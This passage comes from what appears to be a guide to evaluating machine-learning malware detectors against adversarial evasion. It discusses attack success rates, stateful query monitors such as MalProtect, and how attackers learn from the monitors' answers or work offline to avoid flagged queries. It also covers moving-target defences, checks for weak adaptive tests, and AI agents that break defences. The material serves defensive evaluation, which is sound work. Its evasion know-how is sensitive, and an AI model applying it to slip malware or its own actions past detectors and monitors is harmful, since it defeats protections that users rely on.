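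To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of files can get through within 100 attempts, an evaluator needs 59 randomly chosen files that each survive all 100, or 5,900 attempts in total. The fictional product Fernlock promised that at most 5% of programs would get through within 1,000 submissions each. To extend that claim from the test programs to similar malware, its evaluator would need 59 programs to survive 1,000 submissions each. Even a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, if it applied equally to every program, would let about 63% of them get past Fernlock within 1,000 submissions.

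As in any attack test, these limits apply only to the attack that the evaluator ran.

### Choosing variants with an older classifier

A large dataset from May 2026 shows what can happen when variants are chosen using a different model from the target. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran published alteration tools on two collections of Windows malware and kept at most one variant of each original. They chose each variant mainly by its score from EMBER, a classifier trained on files from 2018, while trying to avoid large increases in file size.

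Before the alterations, EMBER detected 18,750 files in the first collection and 25,204 in the second. Afterward, it missed 98.4% and 92.2% of them. EMBER was also used to choose among the candidates, so these are close to any-of-*N* rates. *N* looks small, averaging two or three finished candidates per original, but most of the tools had already tried many changes against a classifier before producing a candidate.

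Newer detectors did much better. EMBER2024, a classifier trained on more recent files, detected 97.6% of the first collection before alteration, and the tools that targeted it had relatively little success. Among ten leading antivirus products, most also resisted the altered files well, though some other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. The versions on VirusTotal can differ from those customers use, for example by lacking cloud analysis.

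The results for the leading products probably understate what an attacker with access to them could do. The variants were chosen with EMBER, and this selection may have discarded others that would have worked better against a particular product. Košťál and Jureček suspect this happened in the second collection, where detection by the leading products fell less than in the first, although variants from some individual tools had lowered detection by certain products considerably.

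They also cite an earlier test in which a tool trained to alter malware to fool EMBER succeeded against EMBER 53.84% of the time, but against commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average. Random changes worked better against those products, succeeding 11.65% of the time.

Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the altered files still worked, so the 98.4% may include broken ones. One tool also sometimes returned a file unchanged, or returned the same output for several different originals. The researchers replaced those files in the final dataset, but counting them as separate variants would have overstated *N*.

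### AI-linked malware outside the laboratory

Language models could make it easier to produce many variants. In *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to rewrite the code of 200 Android apps. An unprotected classifier gave the right family label to about 95% of ordinary test apps, but to only 48% of rewritten versions of apps from its training set and 34% of rewritten versions of other apps. A malicious app with the wrong family label hasn't necessarily evaded detection, however. The test also didn't involve choosing among several rewritten versions of an app, and the researchers never turned the rewritten code into working apps.

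Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in data from the computers of the company's customers. Only 12 had appeared there, and all 12 had triggered alerts.

A count of samples doesn't measure the number of attacks. One of the 12 samples, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations and caused over 9,600 alerts. Seven others were versions of the FunkSec ransomware that its developer built within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from a language model. If so, it is a real case of someone using a model to produce variants quickly, although the company's products detected all seven.

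The 12 in 405 figure is reasonable evidence that most publicly known AI-linked malware hadn't reached this company's customers during the period studied. It doesn't mean that 97% of attacks failed, because many of the samples were research demonstrations never meant for real victims, and the criteria were broad enough to include ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename. The data from customers' computers also ended in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so it doesn't cover attacks since then.

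The detection of all 12 files is weaker evidence than it looks. The team searched for exact file hashes, so any variant that differed by a single byte from the 405 known samples would not have matched. A variant that evaded every product would also be unlikely to appear in a public collection, so the search favoured malware that someone had already detected. Even if the 12 were a random sample of independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the share of variants that evade detection would be about 22%. Seven of the 12 belong to one family, so the real uncertainty is greater.

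In the malware samples Unit 42 found on customers' computers, AI changed how attackers wrote the malware but didn't help it evade detection. Unit 42 concludes the same about malware in general, but its data can't support that because it doesn't include how many variants the attackers made, how many they tested before release, or how many got through unnoticed.

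## Testing defences that watch for repeated queries

An attacker may send the product hundreds of variants of one file. Most detectors assess each file separately, without considering earlier submissions. A stateful defence keeps a record of those submissions and compares each new file with it, so it can detect someone probing the system.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this defence for image classifiers. Its detector kept a separate record for each account and cancelled accounts whose submissions were too similar. That works only if new accounts are hard to get. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues attacked this detector in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), and the fastest attacks needed only two or three accounts on average. Several later defences keep one record for all users.

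### How MalProtect works

MalProtect, which Rashid and Such designed for malware detectors, examines each submission before the classifier does. It works on lists of yes-or-no features. When a file arrives, MalProtect adds its list to a history of the latest 10,000 submissions from all users and drops the oldest. It then calculates six scores:

| Score | What it measures | Uses the history |
|---|---|---|
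| 1 | How close the file is to the most similar earlier submission | Yes |
| 2 | How many features it shares with an earlier submission | Yes |
| 3A | Whether it has unusually many features for a training file | No |
| 3B | Whether it has unusually many features for a recent submission | Yes |
| 4A | Whether its mix of features is unusual for a training file | No |
| 4B | Whether its mix of features is unusual for a recent submission | Yes |

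The first score is (*a* − *d*)/*a*, where *d* is the number of features in which the file differs from the most similar earlier submission and *a* is the average difference between training files. If training files differ by 80 features on average and the new file differs from an earlier one by four, the score is 0.95. The second score is included because altered malware must still keep the features that its harmful behaviour depends on. Scores 4A and 4B come from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a feature list and then reconstructs it. Its reconstruction errors are larger for unusual files because it was trained on ordinary ones.

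A small model uses the six scores to predict whether an attack is under way. Rashid and Such trained two versions of this model on more than 1,000 examples of simulated attacks and normal use. If the model finds no attack, the classifier labels the file. Otherwise MalProtect returns "malware" without using the classifier, so an alarm looks like an ordinary detection in the combined output.

### What happened under attack

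Rashid and Such put MalProtect in front of six classifiers that all had some defence against altered files already. They used one Windows collection and two Android ones. The table shows results for an attacker who has the classifier's training data but doesn't know about MalProtect. Success rates are averages over the classifiers. The rate without MalProtect is the peak, and the rate with it is for the better of its two versions.

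| Collection | Attack success without MalProtect | With MalProtect | Submissions before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 13% | About 6 |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 5% | About 6 |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 6% | About 2 |

Three stateful defences from other fields did much worse. The best of them on each collection had average attack success rates of 37.5%, 19.3% and 62%, and the defence with 19.3% also flagged far too many benign files.

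MalProtect's memory may have contributed less to these results than it seems. Rashid and Such measured the influence of each score and found that 4A had the most in every version and on every collection, ahead of the similarity scores. Score 4A compares a file only with the training data, so it would work just as well without any history. This makes it an adversary detector like *g*. Detection after two submissions on DREBIN fits this explanation, since the attacker has hardly repeated anything by then. An evaluator could check this by removing the four scores that use the history, retraining the decision model and running the attacks again.

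Full knowledge of MalProtect didn't significantly raise the adaptive attacker's success rate. In some cases the rate fell as the attacker tried harder to make files look normal, probably because this undid changes that had helped to fool the classifier. As with the mimicry result for PAD-SMA, this suggests that the better-informed attack was a poor one. The attack was a modified version of the earlier one, and the test covered only the Android collections and one of the six classifiers. The result is weak evidence that MalProtect can withstand someone who knows its design.

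### What else the test has to report

The number of submissions before detection is hard to interpret without the number an attack needs to succeed. In most of the MalProtect tests, 100 or fewer submissions were enough to evade an unprotected classifier, so detection after six leaves a wide margin on average. But some attacks succeed almost at once and don't show up in an average, so the evaluator should also report the share of attacks that succeed before the first alarm.

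False alarms are a particular risk when ordinary users submit similar files. A developer may scan every new build of one program, and thousands of customers may download the same installer on the same day. If all users share one query history, the second copy of that installer matches an earlier submission in every feature and gets the highest possible first score. Rashid and Such found that MalProtect's false-positive rate stayed close to the classifier's own, but they tested it with randomly chosen benign files. An evaluator also needs to include successive versions and repeated copies of the same benign programs, submitted by ordinary users.

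Storage and delay both depend on the length of the history. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that, for image classifiers, a longer history makes the defence more reliable but takes more space. Rashid and Such give the storage for 10,000 submissions as about 0.08 MB, which is surely too low. That is eight bytes per file, whereas a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features takes 1,250 bytes without compression. The true figure could be around 12 MB for AndroZoo and 74 MB for DREBIN, which has more features, but both are still small amounts of storage.

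Delay is the more serious problem. With a history of 10,000 submissions, a check took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the worst case, and this time grew in proportion to the history's length. The SLIFER paper reports that cloud engines receive seven million malicious programs a week. At that rate, 10,000 submissions cover less than 15 minutes, even before counting benign files. A history covering a whole day would have to be at least 100 times as long, and each check could then take 40 seconds or more without faster hardware or a better search. Rashid and Such accept that a slow attack might outlast the history. They consider such an attack less practical, partly because the attacker would have to know the history's length, but an evaluator who follows Kerckhoffs's principle should assume that the attacker knows it.

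The evaluator also has to state what happens after an alarm. If the system answers "malware", as MalProtect does, the attacker loses one submission. Cancelling the account or alerting an analyst may end the attack, but is also much harder on an innocent user.

### Counting the queries that cost the attacker most

Attack studies usually report the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is incomplete for security products, because a query that the product labels as bad can lead to a suspended account while one that it accepts costs almost nothing. They write the attacker's cost as

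cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged,

where *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of one that the product flags.

Researchers found that an image classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries made by standard attacks, so they designed attacks that would have fewer queries flagged. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, a standard attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while a redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The redesigned attack would cost 38% more if every query had the same price. But if the service restricted an account after seven violations, the redesigned attack would use up 12 accounts instead of 25.

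Some of the redesigned attacks cut flagged queries by less than half but made hundreds of times as many unflagged ones, which lowers the attacker's total cost only if a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises this work for overlooking the cost of unflagged queries. The formula does include that cost, *c*₀, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set it to zero in their experiments. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

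Costs differ between products and are hard to estimate, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and letting readers apply their own estimates. For a stateful malware detector, the evaluator should also separately count the submissions that the stateful layer identified as probing. A file that the classifier labels malicious is a flagged query, but it doesn't show that the defence has noticed an attack, since plenty of honest users submit malware to find out what it is. Fernlock's threat model could then allow, say, 1,000 submissions per program, of which at most 50 may be flagged.

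### When the defence's answers help the attacker

Feng and colleagues tested four stateful defences, three for images and one for malware on industrial devices. The best of them had held standard attacks to almost 0% success. But for each defence, some adaptive attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries would have cost from under $1 to about $18 at the prices of commercial image services.

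A defence that watches for repeated queries is reliable only if attackers can't learn from its responses how to evade it. Here they could, because each rejection or ban reveals something about which queries the defence classes as similar. The attacks used this information and required no prior knowledge of which defence, if any, was in place.

The malware defence was weak even against standard attacks. One succeeded 91% of the time and another 57%, so the defence needed a better test from the start. The best adaptive attacks had a 100% success rate, averaging 615 to 985 queries. These attacks changed the model's numerical inputs, and the study doesn't report whether the altered programs would still run.

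A stricter similarity threshold raised the false-positive rate of the image defence Blacklight from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how well a broad class of these defences can detect attacks at a given false-positive rate.

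Feng and colleagues didn't test MalProtect. It answers "malware" when it raises an alarm, which hides the alarm better than an open rejection does. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier can often tell such an answer from the classifier's own verdict, as with Fernlock's *g*.

Later defences look at whole sequences of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones and looks for the pattern that an attacker's search leaves. On image data, this cut the average success of the adaptive attacks to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% and 87.72% for two older defences. The false-positive rate was 0.04%. Detection took about 20 queries on average instead of five, and the most effective attack, which had a 20% success rate, sometimes succeeded within ten. The defence also clears its records every 24 hours, which its designers acknowledge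 could help a long-running attack. These are good results against an attack developed to beat older defences, but nobody in the study designed an attack to evade sequence analysis.

### Watching how the scores change

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) addresses the problem of innocent users who submit similar files. Its example is a security camera, which produces thousands of nearly identical pictures. The classifier's scores for those pictures vary more or less at random. But an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. The proposed defence groups similar queries, then runs a statistical test for such a trend on any group of at least 15.

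The defence recognised all 100 attack sequences on each of two image collections and raised no alarm on 300 harmless ones, including 100 from cameras. With its usual settings, Blacklight raised an alarm on at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to avoid those false alarms, it missed about half of the attacks.

A second test used a stream of ordinary pictures with attacks mixed in, and the reported false-positive rates were 0% and 6%. This rate is the share of flagged queries that were innocent, so it depends on how common attacks are. Attacks make up a much smaller share of queries on a real service, so the 6% would probably be much higher there. Detection took 20 queries on average on one collection and 45 on the other. The defence needed about 25 MB of memory at most and a few milliseconds per query.

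The adaptive test tried only two attacks on 20 pictures from each collection, and it covered only the first stage of the defence. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but for one attack on one collection, zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The attacks may also have been too weak. On one collection they never beat Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had beaten it there 82% and 98% of the time with the same two kinds of attack.

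The study did not test the method on malware, and software may be harder to handle than camera pictures. Each build of a program is based on the one before, so the scores of a developer's successive submissions might also show a trend.

### Changing the model that answers

A moving-target defence varies the model that answers queries rather than looking for attacks, so what an attacker learns from one answer may not apply to the next. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four of these defences on the same three collections, alongside some ordinary defences. Query attacks by someone who saw only the verdicts succeeded 72% of the time on DREBIN, 69% on SLEIPNIR and 90.3% on AndroZoo, averaged over all the defences.

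Two of the four defences, DeepMTD and MTDeep, hardly changed the models they used. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and MTDeep's selection method kept choosing the same one. The other two, Morphence and StratDef, did better in some tests, but the better-informed query attack still succeeded against them much of the time. Morphence also raised more false alarms than most of the other defences.

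If a defence can give the same file different verdicts, evaluators also need to measure how often a successful file gets through when it is resubmitted. Rashid and Such submitted each successful file 100 times. Against most of the defences, it got through every time. Against StratDef on the Windows collection, files from a transfer attack got through 53% of the time on average. At that rate, about half the customers who received such a file would be protected. But an attacker who needed only one success would have a 78% chance of getting it within two submissions, if each submission had an independent 53% chance.

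Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026), in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, distinguish defences that rotate among fixed models from those that make new models while running, and consider the second kind more effective. The 2023 results are less clear. StratDef, which chooses from a fixed set, did better against transfer attacks, but Morphence, which makes new models, did slightly better against query attacks with few submissions.

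Rashid and Such point out that a moving-target defence can't detect when it is under attack, and recommend combining it with a stateful one. They tested the stateful defence MalProtect in front of six classifiers, including the moving-target defences Morphence and StratDef, and the success rate of query attacks there never went much above 20%.

### Work that the defence never sees

A defence that watches queries can only react to queries that reach it. An attacker who has extracted a layer, or trained a substitute as in the Gmail study, can do the whole search on another computer and submit one finished file. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such an attack makes no flagged queries to the target while preparing the file.

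Designers of stateful defences have known this from the start. The 2019 paper proposed combining its detector with a separate defence against transfer attacks, and Feng and colleagues left those attacks out of their study, treating them as a different problem. MalProtect kept its accuracy above 90% when Rashid and Such mixed transfer files into its submissions, but they used attacks that weren't designed for malware and suggest that this made the files easier to detect.

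Changing models didn't reliably stop transfer attacks either. An attacker who had the training data and sent no queries while preparing the files had a success rate against the moving-target defences of at least 55% on DREBIN and mostly above 80% on AndroZoo. The rate was much lower on the Windows collection, where the test allowed fewer kinds of change to the files.

The evaluator should therefore run both a transfer attack and a query attack and report the two rates separately. Fernlock's classifier runs on the customer's device, so adding MalProtect to Fernlock's cloud would not reveal the week of computation that the threat model allows the attacker on a copy of *f*. MalProtect could detect only what the attacker then submitted to get past *g*.

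## Telling a strong defence from a weak test

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. One working attack is enough to prove a defence weak, but failed attacks can't prove it strong, because somebody may later build a better one. PAD-SMA's designers found no gradient attack that beat their Android defence more than 17% of the time, but researchers in a later study beat it 95% of the time. Researchers who defend image classifiers had repeatedly made the same mistake of trusting weak tests, and most of the advice on avoiding it comes from their field.

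### Three rounds of broken defences

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered images. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

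Two of the ten are built much like the Android defences DNN+ and ICNN, one with an extra output class for altered inputs and the other with a separate network. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the images from an oblivious attack. An adaptive attack then succeeded every time against both, with changes only about a tenth larger on average. The attack's success depended heavily on its objective, the number that the search tries to improve. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often made a defence look far stronger than it was.

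A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Such attacks usually rely on gradients to decide what to change, and in seven of the nine defences the gradients were useless for this. Some of these defences included a step such as rounding, which has no helpful gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time it was calculated, and others chained so many calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew too large to use.

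Images that fooled these models still existed, but the usual attacks couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the misleading gradients with approximations and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. One of them had already been checked for the warning signs of misleading gradients, and the new attacks didn't contradict the claims made for it.

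By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past them all. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

The successful attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Their attacks were also more complicated than the successful ones, which made it harder to find out why they failed.

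Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random. But they reported every defence they chose, so they didn't hide any that held up. Their results are strong evidence that calling a test "adaptive" guarantees very little. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) describes a similar pattern in defences for language models, many of which failed against stronger adaptive attacks.

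Researchers have turned these failures into checks on the attack itself. Three of them are useful for malware detectors, although each needs some adjustment.

### With unlimited changes, the attack should always succeed

An attacker who may change an image without limit can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so the attack's success rate should reach 100% once the permitted changes are large enough. If it levels off at, say, 80%, Carlini and colleagues conclude that somebody has applied the attack incorrectly. They recommend plotting the success rate against the size of the permitted changes until it reaches 100%.

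This doesn't carry over directly to malware. Replacing ransomware with a calculator would get the file past any sensible detector, but the file would no longer be malware. If attackers may only make changes that preserve the harmful behaviour, some files may have no version that evades the pipeline, so the highest possible attack success rate may be below 100%.

The evaluator can still run the check in feature space, by dropping the requirement that the file work and letting the attack change the list of numbers freely. The detector allows some benign files, so lists that evade it exist, and a sound attack should find one every time. If it does, but the same attack fails on real programs, the hard part is turning the numbers into a working program. That may be a real strength of the defence, or the alteration tool may just be bad at this step.

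The check also depends on having a sound objective. Suppose that the classifier and the adversary detector each flag a file that scores above 0.5, and the attack looks for the variant with the lowest average score:

| Variant | Classifier's score | Adversary detector's score | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Flagged |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Evades both |

The attack will choose A, which fails, over B, which would have succeeded, and more computation can't fix this. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent because a better score on it doesn't mean a more successful attack. They found the problem in several of the thirteen evaluations. An evaluator can look for it by checking whether the variants that score best on the objective are the ones that evade the detector.

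### More effort should not reduce success

An attack should never succeed less often when the attacker is allowed more steps or more changes, because the larger allowance includes everything the smaller one permits. For example, an attacker allowed 1,000 steps can stop after 100, and one allowed to change 50 features can choose to change ten. If success does fall, the search may be getting stuck or taking steps so large that it jumps past the answer.

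Sometimes the cause is a bug in how the attack records its results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that many attacks return the last variant they produce, even if it fails and an earlier one succeeded. The four most popular Python libraries all had this flaw in their versions of one standard gradient attack. A longer run can then discard a success that a shorter run would have reported.

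If the attack's success rate is still rising when the test ends, the evaluator stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate stays the same.

Larger alterations to malware can make it easier to detect, as in some of the signature tests by Ponte and colleagues. Each change also risks breaking the program. An attack that makes exactly 50 changes may therefore do worse than one that makes exactly ten, even if nothing is wrong with the test. The check applies only to an attack that makes *up to* 50 changes and keeps any working variant it finds.

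### Knowing more should not make the attack worse

An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, just as they can ignore separate access to the layers. An adaptive attack should therefore do at least as well as an oblivious one, a white-box attack at least as well as a query attack, and any serious attack at least as well as random changes. When a better-informed attack does worse, it usually has a bad objective or misleading gradients. There was this kind of warning sign in the results of the adaptive attack on MalProtect.

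This comparison, too, works only if both attackers are allowed to make the same changes. If a query attack on real programs beats a white-box attack on lists of numbers, the white-box result is not the worst case, though this doesn't prove that the white-box attack has a bug.

An evaluator can also check an attack by running it on a version of the defence that ought to fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on models that are already known to be weak or that the evaluator has deliberately broken. For a classifier with an adversary detector, the evaluator could raise the threshold τ until the detector never flags anything. The adaptive attack should then succeed about as often as an attack on the classifier alone. If it doesn't, the attack has a fault unrelated to the detector.

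An attack that passes all these checks may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole list, and following it without thinking is likely to do more harm than good.

### The checks applied to a recent malware defence

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) proposes a defence for Windows malware detectors that must handle millions of files a day. The defence estimates how unsure the classifier is about each file. When the classifier is unsure, the defence gives more weight to a second model that uses simpler features, and it rounds the feature values more coarsely. It takes 1.76 times as long as the plain classifier, while adversarial training took ten times as long in the same study.

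The defence cut the average attack success rate from 72.3% to 34.4%. The results for individual attacks are more informative:

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| 20 smaller steps | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| Steps whose size adjusts automatically | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| Search for the smallest change that works | 72.6% | 37.2% |
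| Adaptive attack on the defence | – | 31.5% |
| Query attack that uses scores | – | 24.3% |
| Query attack that uses only labels | – | 18.7% |

The first check raises a doubt about the attacks, because they failed more than a quarter of the time even though the network was undefended and the attacker had its full details. The limit on changes may have been tight, or the attacks may not have been working well. A plot of success against the size of the changes would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

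The evidence on the second check is mixed. The twenty-step attack beat the one-step attack, as it should, even with a smaller limit on the changes. But the attack that adjusts its own step size to avoid badly chosen steps did worse than the one with fixed steps. The paper doesn't state the limit for that attack, so this result only hints at a weak test.

The third check gives the clearest warning. The white-box attacks beat the query attacks, but the adaptive attack, which allowed for the defence's rounding and randomness, did worse than two of the standard attacks in the table. It was also limited to 50 queries per file, while one query attack had up to 5,000. An attacker with the model's full details could easily make more than 50.

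Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that the similar success rates across different kinds of attack show robustness rather than misleading gradients. I think a weak adaptive attack would explain the rates at least as well, because an attack built for this defence should succeed more often than the others. The 34.4% success rate is also an average over attacks. A real attacker would use the most successful one, which raises the figure to at least 37.2%.

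In a separate test of attacks that "preserve functionality", the researchers report a success rate of 24.9%, but they checked the structure of the altered files, such as their import tables, and not what the files did when run. The defence may well stop half of the standard attacks with little overhead, which would be worth having, but a buyer can't tell from these results how it would do against somebody who had studied it. Their code is public, so another team could run a longer adaptive attack and find out.

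### A retrained detector needs a new attack

After a successful attack, the vendor often adds the altered files to the training data and retrains the detector. Submitting the same files again is then a poor test, because the detector has just been trained on them. The evaluator has to run the attack again on the new model to produce new altered files.

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, show how much difference this can make. They trained a separate Windows malware detector for each of three malware families and attacked it with a published tool that learns which alterations work. They then retrained each detector once on the altered files and attacked it again. In a third experiment, they kept alternating between attack and retraining until the attack found little or nothing new. The table shows how often a fresh attack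 evaded each version:

| Malware family | Original detector | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Retraining once nearly solved the problem for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. The DCRat detector had 99% accuracy on unaltered files afterwards, so a vendor who measured only that accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

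The number of evasive files didn't fall steadily from round to round. For DCRat, the attack produced 155 in each of three rounds before it stopped working. For Strab, it produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 over five rounds. A vendor who stopped after the third round, when the attack seemed to be weakening, would have missed the rise to 99 in the fourth.

Repeated retraining also increased the number of queries needed per successful attack, from an average of about 31 against the original Strab detector to 3,118 against the final version. This increase is useful if the product limits or monitors queries, but the 3,118 figure comes from the only Strab file that still got through.

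The percentages fit a test with only about 50 malicious files per family, since 1.89% is one in 53. Even with no evasions in 50 files, the 95% upper limit on the true evasion rate is about 6%. Each detector also had to recognise only one family among 250 malicious and 250 benign files, which is much easier than what a real product has to do.

The same tool produced both the training files and the test files, which is a bigger problem. Carlini and colleagues consider this dangerous even when the tool is the strongest attack available, because another attack may be stronger once the detector has been trained against that one. Jurečková and colleagues describe the result as "near-total immunity", but they have shown this only against one tool. The next test should use a different attack, preferably one that can make changes the first tool couldn't.

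Training against a weak attack can even be counterproductive. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that, combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attacks used in training had often failed to find altered images that fooled the models, so the models had learned little from them.

### AI agents that test defences

Retesting every defence after every change takes a lot of expert time, so automating it would help. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it anyway. The agent receives the paper and code for an image-classifier defence and has to produce images that defeat it.

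The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In March 2025, one agent defeated 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations defeated 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores don't show what agents can do now. The benchmark also covers only images, so an agent doesn't have to keep a program working.

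Retesting is also difficult because published code is often hard to run. The researchers who built the benchmark started with 211 suitable papers that had published code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. If nobody else can run a defence, its original score stands even if the test was weak.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

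A mathematical guarantee avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of. For malware, the most natural guarantee comes from monotone classifiers, whose malicious score cannot fall when someone adds features to a file.

Take a classifier with three yes-or-no features: whether a program contains encryption code, whether it can connect to the internet, and whether it has a help menu. An ordinary classifier might give two points for each of the first two features and subtract two for the help menu, because legitimate programs are more likely to have one. It flags any program that scores at least three. A monotone classifier can't subtract points, so here it ignores the help menu:

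| Program | Encryption | Internet | Help menu | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Yes | Yes | No | 4, flagged | 4, flagged |
| The same ransomware with a help menu | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2, allowed | 4, flagged |
| Legitimate backup program | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2, allowed | 4, flagged |
| Ransomware with its internet code hidden | Yes | No | No | 2, allowed | 2, allowed |

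The attacker gets past the ordinary classifier by adding a help menu, but no addition can get past the monotone one. As a result, the monotone classifier raises a false alarm on the backup program, which has exactly the same three features as the altered ransomware. Any classifier that uses only those features must treat the two alike. The last row shows that the guarantee does not cover hiding a feature, which lowers the monotone score as well.

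Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out two conditions for such a guarantee. Let φ(*z*) be the features of the original file, φ(*z′*) those of the altered file, and *s* the classifier's score.

- No permitted change may lower any feature, so φ(*z′*) ≥ φ(*z*) in every position.
- The classifier must be monotone, so a list of features that is at least as high in every position gets at least as high a score.

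Together these give *s*(φ(*z′*)) ≥ *s*(φ(*z*)). If the original scored above the threshold, so does every altered version.

The first condition is easy to overlook. Many detectors use the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value as a feature. An attacker can lower that share by adding other bytes, without removing anything, so a monotone classifier that uses such features has no guarantee.

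Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one if its features are processed in the right way. This is little help in building a robust detector, because the proof constructs the new features from an existing robust detector's ranking of files.

### What the guarantee costs

In their experiments, Gimenez and colleagues compared the large standard feature set from EMBER with 40 features that they had chosen because an attacker would find them hard to reduce. For each detector, they ran eight published attacks on 200 malicious files that it had caught. The last column shows the share of files that stayed detected under all eight:

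| Detector | Features | ROC-AUC | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest without easily lowered features | EMBER | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | Chosen 40 | 69.0% | 100% |
| Monotone decision trees | Chosen 40 | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | Chosen 40 | 94.6% | 98.5% |

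On the EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one, because the features broke the first condition. On the chosen features, the monotone detectors resisted every attack, as expected from the theorem. But they were poor at detecting malware, with a ROC-AUC of 69%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

The researchers designed ERDALT to keep most of the accuracy. It learns from 1,033 altered files which features attackers can lower, then combines features so that those alterations cannot lower the result. Suppose an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one. The count of the first function goes down and the count of the second goes up, but their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can use the sum. A monotone network then classifies the file.

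ERDALT has no guarantee against alterations that were missing from its training examples, and Gimenez and colleagues call it empirically robust, not certified. Its 96% therefore depends on how good the attacks were. Each attack saw only the detector's output and had 60 seconds per file, which is not a demanding test. Two simpler detectors in the table did better than ERDALT on both measures, so the case for using it is not yet strong. The ordinary random forest on 40 features, which Gimenez and colleagues consider the best compromise, has no guarantee either.

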